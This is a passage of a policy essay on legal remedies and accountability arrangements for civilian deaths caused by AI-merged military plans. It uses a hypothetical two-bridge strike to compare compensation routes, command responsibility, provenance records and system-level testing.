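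Iranians are trying several of these routes. Families from Minab appeared at a first civil hearing in Tehran in November, according to *‘They never came home’* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV. An Iranian vice-president said the government had sent evidence to courts in five countries, according to *Iran pokrenuo pravne postupke u SAD i četiri evropske zemlje zbog napada* (2026). A judgment from Tehran would be hard to enforce abroad, and the foreign courts will have to rule on immunity first. In another suit, eight bereaved Iranians and an Iranian-American organisation are asking a US federal court to declare that the president attacked Iran without constitutional authority, according to Common Dreams' *In ‘Pioneering’ Case, Iran War Victims Ask Court to Declare Trump Assault* (2026). A ruling in their favour would decide who may start a war but would not show that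 any particular strike was unlawful.

Governments sometimes pay to end a dispute. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families of the 248 Iranian victims $61.8 million, about $249,000 per victim, without admitting liability. At that rate, the families of the 60 people on the south bridge would receive about $15 million, compared with $360,000 at the Kunduz rate. Iran's lawsuit probably explains the higher rate better than any difference between the victims does.

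### Paying without proof of a breach

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts" to close part of this gap. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation. In a 2016 article on autonomous weapons, Crootof argued that states should be liable for serious violations of the law of war even when no individual is criminally responsible. Her later article *War Torts* (2022) proposes that states pay for civilian harm from both unlawful and lawful acts in armed conflict.

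The later proposal would greatly change a case like the two-bridge plan. The families would have to show that the attack caused the deaths, but not what the commander expected or whether a new estimate was feasible. Even if the 04:00 estimate had been right, the families of the 2 people whose deaths were proportionate could claim compensation. At present they have no right to any, as Jenks pointed out about lawful attacks generally. Crootof compares this with domestic law, where tort and criminal law coexist and serve different aims. She also expects states to take more care if they have to pay.

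That incentive could be weak. Fifteen million dollars is very little to a large military, and if the national treasury pays, the office that bought the planning software may not notice. Charging states for lawful civilian deaths seems unlikely to make killing more attractive, because states currently owe nothing for those deaths. Critics' objection that a fixed payment would make civilian deaths a routine expense is more serious for unlawful attacks, where a government could pay quickly to avoid an investigation. A scheme would have to ensure that payment did not close the case.

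The scheme also faces practical objections. Someone would have to decide whose weapon killed a person in a city under fire from both sides. An attacker could have to pay for the deaths of civilians whom the defender used as shields. Armed groups might have no money, and a state that takes great care would still pay for accidents. Above all, states would have to agree to the scheme, and the most powerful ones have resisted much smaller obligations. A voluntary fund that pays without an admission of liability would be easier to create, but a government could close it at any time.

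### Suing the supplier

The integrator looks like a better defendant than the state because it has money, it has no sovereign immunity of its own, and its test report is evidence against it. But American courts have often protected military suppliers. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a supplier of military equipment is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about any dangers known to the supplier but not to the government. An integrator that withheld its test report from the government would probably fail the last condition.

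The integrator might still win on another ground. After the *Vincennes* disaster, relatives of some of the passengers sued the US government and companies that had helped build the ship's air-defence system. A federal appeals court dismissed both claims in 1992. The judges reasoned that the military owes no duty of reasonable care to people it directs force against in combat, and that suits against the manufacturers would indirectly create such a duty. Lawyers have since argued, as far as the Supreme Court, over how much protection contractors have when they break the military's instructions. The families' chances would therefore improve if the integrator's contract had required it to hand over its test results.

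They would also have to prove that the defect caused the deaths, and the integrator would blame the staff who relied on an old figure. Palantir's statement about Minab suggests how a supplier would begin its defence. Palantir's later change to Maven would be of limited help to a plaintiff, because US federal courts do not admit repairs made after an accident as evidence that a product was defective.

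### What the families could get

The table applies these routes to the two-bridge plan, assuming that the attacking state is the United States.

| Route | Facts | Money | Punishment | Reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military investigation | Potentially the fullest account, if the force publishes it | Small voluntary payments | Reprimands or loss of command | A new rule on estimates, if investigators examine the merge |
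| Claim by the victims' government | Whatever the state discloses or a tribunal can infer | Full compensation, if a tribunal has jurisdiction and finds a breach | None for individuals | Assurances that it will not happen again |
| War torts, if states adopted them | Enough to show who caused the deaths | Compensation without proof of a breach | None for individuals | Depends on which office bears the cost |
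| Suit against the integrator | Internal tests, if the case gets far enough | Possibly a large sum, but probably nothing | None for soldiers | Better testing, if suppliers fear losing |

The families might have to choose between some of these. An engineer who expects a lawsuit or an officer who expects a reprimand has good reason to say little to investigators. The US Air Force deals with this by holding two separate investigations after an aircraft accident. One is a confidential safety investigation, whose witness statements commanders cannot use for discipline, and the other produces a public report. A similar arrangement for AI planners could help engineers find the missing rule on road closures sooner. But the families would not see the confidential testimony, and the public report could omit the integrator's test results unless the force's purchase contract gave it the right to obtain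 and publish them.

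## Ways to fix responsibility before a plan is used

Before anyone uses a merged plan, a force can decide who will answer for it. It can make the approving commander responsible for the whole plan, name a person responsible for each part, make the integrator responsible for the merge, or take responsibility as an organisation. Being responsible here means having to explain a failure and accept the consequences, such as dismissal or a financial penalty. It does not make anyone guilty of a crime if they lacked the knowledge that the crime requires.

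### The commander owns the whole plan

In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Cody Nichols (2026), a US Air Force cyber officer, argues that commanders of AI agents must own "every authority and risk". Nichols explains that a human subordinate who receives authority also becomes answerable for using it. An agent can receive the task, but it has no career to lose and no guilty mind, so its share of the responsibility returns to the commander. Nichols wants to prevent people from using their agents' actions to avoid responsibility.

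Commanders who expect to be held responsible for everything have a strong reason to ask how often merges go wrong. Nichols would also give them the means to act on what they learn. Each trial unit would have ten people, including a lawyer and a technical certifying officer, and could retrain some of its own models. Nichols's only direct experience of commanding agents is a hobby, running a set of them in a basement to find underpriced computer hardware, and Nichols admits that this does not carry over to combat.

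The commander of the two-bridge plan had none of these means. Under this arrangement, the commander would be held responsible for all 60 deaths and might well lose their command. The investigation would be short, but the rule on stale estimates would still be missing when the next commander arrived. The integrator and the office that bought the software would have less reason to look for faults if they knew someone else would take the blame.

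### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little control over the failure. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct indicator of the water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but the control room had misled them, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. The figure of 2 on the commander's screen was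 misleading in much the same way as the full tank. The software had also filtered the options the commander saw. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes this problem.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerized radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. The two-bridge commander could not see the fault either, but 60 deaths on a bridge would be news the same day, before any inquiry. Elish writes about perceived blame, not legal liability. A criminal court would probably acquit the commander, so the danger is mainly to their career and reputation.

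Defenders of full command ownership can reply that nobody forces a commander to trust the software. The article in The Cove on AI-derived targets ends with a reminder to Australian officers: "You can say no." A commander could also limit the software's use, for example by letting it plan supply routes but not strikes. On this view, a commander who chooses to use AI planners for their speed also accepts responsibility for their faults.

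But refusing may be hard. *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, a training case from King's College London prepared with the British defence laboratory Dstl, describes an imagined system that recommends decisions to commanders, frees several staff posts and shrinks the forward headquarters. Once those officers have gone, a commander who rejects the software may have nobody to write the plan. Filler adds that refusing AI that could reasonably reduce civilian harm may itself be wrong. If the estimator is usually more accurate than a tired staff officer, a commander who switches it off could cause more deaths than the stale estimates would.

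The reply therefore depends on what the commander knew. It is convincing if the commander changed nothing after reading the report that 30 percent of test merges used stale estimates, but unfair if the commander never saw that report and had no other way to plan.

### An owner for every part

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires an identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, for each AI capability at every stage of its life. Other officials remain accountable for their own contributions. A policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, *AI Decision Support Systems*, recommends human review of every AI-generated target at each stage of targeting, as well as one accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement. A force could likewise make a different officer accountable for each part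 of a plan, such as the civilian estimate, the route plan and the fires plan.

These owners would know their subjects and have good reason to check their parts, but they would also have reason to define those parts narrowly. After the strike, each of the three could truthfully say that their part had passed its checks.

The obvious remedy is to give the merge an owner in the headquarters, as with any other part of the plan. The Australian policy supports this, since it requires all outcomes to be attributable to an identifiable official. But people can only sign for tasks they know about, and Nichols warns that agents create further agents and "issue taskings no human wrote". If the orchestrator adds a forty-first task overnight, somebody must own it by default. Nichols wants forces to count such taskings, which would at least show how much of a plan nobody has signed for.

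### The integrator owns the merge

Hardly anyone proposes this outright. Müller and colleagues come closest. They call integration a safety-critical role and want minimum standards, mandatory training and accountability rules for it. They suggest that integrators log a language model's inputs and outputs, monitor updates to the model, and build a separate system to check its output against law and doctrine. Their proposals concern decisions to go to war, but merging plans requires much the same measures.

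If the integrator were a company, its contract could set a penalty for every stale estimate that reached a commander. The integrator in the two-bridge case would then have had a strong reason to write the missing rule. This arrangement puts more pressure than any of the others on the people who had measured the fault.

As a side effect, the company might protect itself by putting a warning on every plan or forbidding so many uses that the staff stop reading the list. Müller and colleagues expect powerful users to bypass a system they find too restrictive. The company also cannot judge whether a given number of deaths would be excessive, since that depends on the military advantage of a particular attack. A sergeant who connects a new route planner to the orchestrator becomes an integrator too, probably without training. Müller and colleagues say hardly any education for the role exists.

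### The organisation answers as a body

In *Synthesized Command & Control*, published by Breaking Defense, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue that responsibility should cover both decisions and the design that produces them. They still give commanders authority over that design. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) spreads duties more widely, among developers, procurement agencies, commanders, national regulators and international bodies. In the King's College case, the developer is responsible for the system's accuracy, and the military organisation is responsible for training, guidelines and a culture of questioning the software, while the commander remains "ultimately accountable".

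None of these proposals would fully excuse individuals, but they show why a force might take responsibility as a whole. In the two-bridge case, the force would admit the failure, adopt a rule on outdated estimates, and compensate the families, as states would under war torts. Because the force would not need to find a culprit first, engineers and officers could speak more freely about what went wrong. This is probably the best arrangement for learning from the deaths.

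Collective responsibility does not distinguish well between people. Thompson's objection to collective blame applies here, because the manager who read the test report and released the software would be in the same position as the soldier who fired on a lawful order. Britain has partly dealt with this by having each component organisation of the Ministry of Defence nominate its own Responsible AI Senior Officer, though these officers are not closely involved in any particular merge of plans.

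These arrangements can be combined, and for AI planners they probably should be. The commander could be responsible for deciding whether to use the software and whether to attack, the integrator for the merging rules and for disclosing its tests, and a named staff officer for each merged plan. Even if all three did their jobs, the force would still owe the families an answer. But the staff officer's responsibility for the merge will be only nominal if they cannot see how the software built the plan.

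### Records and assumptions

A provenance record is the easiest measure to introduce because software can write most of it. Nichols wants trial units to preserve model versions, mission orders, the tasks given to agents and every human intervention. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would also keep the model's written reasoning. The Senate's draft has a narrower requirement for target selection. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) requires staff to label any product they made with AI. It also tells staff to identify alternative sources of information, and where those sources came from, when AI advises an operator. In the two-bridge case, an officer who looked for another source might have called a patrol near the south bridge and heard about the crowd.

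The record alone would not have stopped the strike, because someone still had to notice that the estimate and the closure conflicted. A plan with 40 tasks and 40 revisions has at least 80 entries, which would take at least 20 minutes to read at 15 seconds each. A busy staff may keep a perfect record but not read it until after people have died. The written reasoning is also less reliable than it looks. Müller and colleagues note that a language model's explanation has sometimes differed from the reasoning it used.

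A shared list of assumptions is more useful before an attack. The estimator's entry might read: "2 civilians on the south bridge at 06:00 if both bridges stay open. Expires at 05:00." Any planner that made an assumption false would have to alert every planner that relied on it. The bridge closure would have contradicted this entry, and the estimate would have expired an hour before the strike.

The condition matters more than the expiry time. If the orchestrator had merged the parts at 04:30, the estimate would not yet have expired, even though the route planner had already scheduled the closure. The condition is also harder to write, because people and software can list only the assumptions they have identified. The estimator worked from traffic data and may have had no explicit information about whether the bridges would stay open.

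Short expiry times also create a lot of work. If each of 40 tasks has five assumptions that expire every hour, a 12-hour planning period requires 2,400 renewals. At 10 seconds each, they take 6 hours and 40 minutes. The staff would soon want a button that renews everything, which would defeat the purpose. They could save time by basing expiry times on how quickly each fact changes, such as a month for a bridge's weight limit and 30 minutes for a crowd estimate. No published trial shows whether such lists reduce errors in plans made by AI agents.

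### A new estimate after every merge

The most direct remedy for the two-bridge plan is to recalculate civilian harm whenever the orchestrator combines the parts. This recalculation would have produced the figure of 60 and stopped the strike.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a similar step in an imagined operation. A target is about to move, so an analyst asks for strike options that use only aircraft already nearby. The available bomb has a larger blast radius, and the software produces a new estimate of civilian harm for the revised option. For a merged plan, a change to roads, times or the movements of other units should trigger a new estimate, as the change of weapon does in their example.

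Many safeguards depend on an estimate of harm that may be wrong. The King's College case recommends a human check on decisions with high civilian risk, and The Cove suggests a second approver when expected harm exceeds a set level. Neither safeguard would necessarily have applied with an estimate of 2. A change in the plan should therefore trigger these checks, whatever the current estimate is.

If an estimate takes 5 minutes, repeating it after each of 40 revisions takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. A force could reduce this by recalculating only after relevant changes and once more for the final version. Faster software would also help. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) says the US Department of Defense has reported that new tools cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 percent in an Army exercise. A cut of that size would reduce the 3 hours and 20 minutes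 to 6 minutes.

Shoker and Dorsey point out that nobody has independently verified this claim, and that saving time is not the same as protecting civilians better. The centre that developed the tools also shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025, so fewer specialists remain to find out whether the tools work. If they do work, they may raise the legal standard because, as Shoker and Dorsey argue, omitting a precaution is harder to excuse once technology has made it feasible.

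This measure could become a dangerous formality. Suppose the orchestrator reruns the estimator at 05:20 but gives it the old traffic data and no information about the closure. The estimator would return 2 again, and the new time beside it would make the commander more confident in a figure that had become less reliable.

### Limits and hand-overs

Annett and Giordano think that human approval at the end of planning comes too late, because the software has already helped position forces and rank targets. Approval at every step would sacrifice the speed that makes AI attractive. They would instead translate the commander's intent into constraints and weights inside the software. Elements such as policy and the mission's aim would stay firm while agents adapted to fast-changing conditions. Sahoo would also have the commander set a budget for irreversible actions. The harder an action is to undo,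 the more of the budget it uses, and when the budget runs out the agent must pause until a person authorises it to continue.

Sahoo's budget would probably have missed the problem in the two-bridge plan. Closing a bridge is easy to reverse, so it would have used very little of the budget, and the commander had personally approved the irreversible part, the strike. A simpler limit would have worked better, such as requiring an officer's approval before agents close a road that evacuees are using. The officer might have asked where the evacuees would go, but would also have needed to know about the strike on the other bridge to see the problem.

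Forty such requests at 2 minutes each would take 80 minutes, and an officer who has approved 39 harmless ones may not read the last one. If people instead approve only unusual changes, someone has to define "unusual" in advance. There is little evidence for these limits. Sahoo illustrates the framework with an invented drone mission, and Annett and Giordano offer a mathematical model but no test results.

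A signed hand-over can help when knowledge stays in the wrong office. Under the Australian policy, an Accountable Officer must document and accept a system's risks and limitations, and communicate them before another officer takes over. Under a rule like this, the integrator might have passed on the 30 percent error rate. However, the policy covers defence officials, so the force would also need a contract that binds the company. The officials it gives as examples, such as capability managers, could also pass the warning to one another correctly without any of them telling the commander.

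The staff could sign hand-overs within a plan too. Before the targeting officer used the estimate, its owner would state in a signed note that it held only while both bridges stayed open. At 3 minutes each, four hand-overs take 12 minutes and forty take 2 hours. A signature shows who received the warning, but not whether they understood it.

The Cove proposes a faster, spoken version. The operator reads out the recommendation, the software's confidence score, the name of the model and any flag on the data, and the commander acknowledges each one before authorising the strike. In the two-bridge case, all four could have sounded reassuring because they don't include the age of the estimate. But the last of the five questions in the legal officer's script, "If you had ten more seconds, what would you ask before authorisation?", might have led someone to ask about the roads. However, the legal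 officer in the article's scenario has only 30 seconds, or 6 seconds per question, and by the twentieth strike of a night both officers could recite the answers without thinking. The Cove presents these procedures as drafts for units to try, and reports no results from using them.

### Testing the whole network

All three planners in the two-bridge plan would have passed if they had been tested separately. Elish describes the same weakness of separate testing in aviation. Regulators certify an autopilot as software, and it counts as working if it gives the pilot the required time to take over. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Elish traces the main causes to the interaction between the automation and the pilots, which no certificate covered.

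Shoker and Dorsey want militaries to test the model together with its data, its screens, the people who use it, the command structure and the pace of operations. They would require states to prove before deployment that the whole system can operate lawfully. For the two-bridge plan, this would mean running the planners and the orchestrator with a real staff, real time pressure and roads that close halfway through.

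These tests take time, but the force can do most of the testing before an operation. At the 0.6 percent rate assumed earlier, testers need about 500 merges to be reasonably sure of seeing one disproportionate plan. At 10 minutes each, that is 83 hours of exercises. Testers may have to repeat the tests after an update to a language model, and The Cove calls for a similar trigger for new legal reviews. Under pressure to finish, testers could choose easy scenarios or give the staff more time than they would have in war.

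The integrator in the two-bridge case had tested its merges and found the fault. The test protected no one because the company could release the software anyway and did not have to tell the commander. A test therefore needs a pass mark set in advance and an official outside the company who can block the release.

Nichols proposes year-long trials in which small units command agents on real missions and record failures, costs and re-evaluations of the models. These trials could produce some of the missing evidence, but they would start with intelligence and cyber operations and stop short of physical attacks, so they would show little about civilian deaths. Exercises could fill part of that gap without risk to anyone. Two groups of staffs could review the same merged plans, some with planted faults, but only one group would have the assumption list or the new estimates. The force could then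 compare how many flawed plans each group approved, how many sound ones it rejected, and how long its reviews took.
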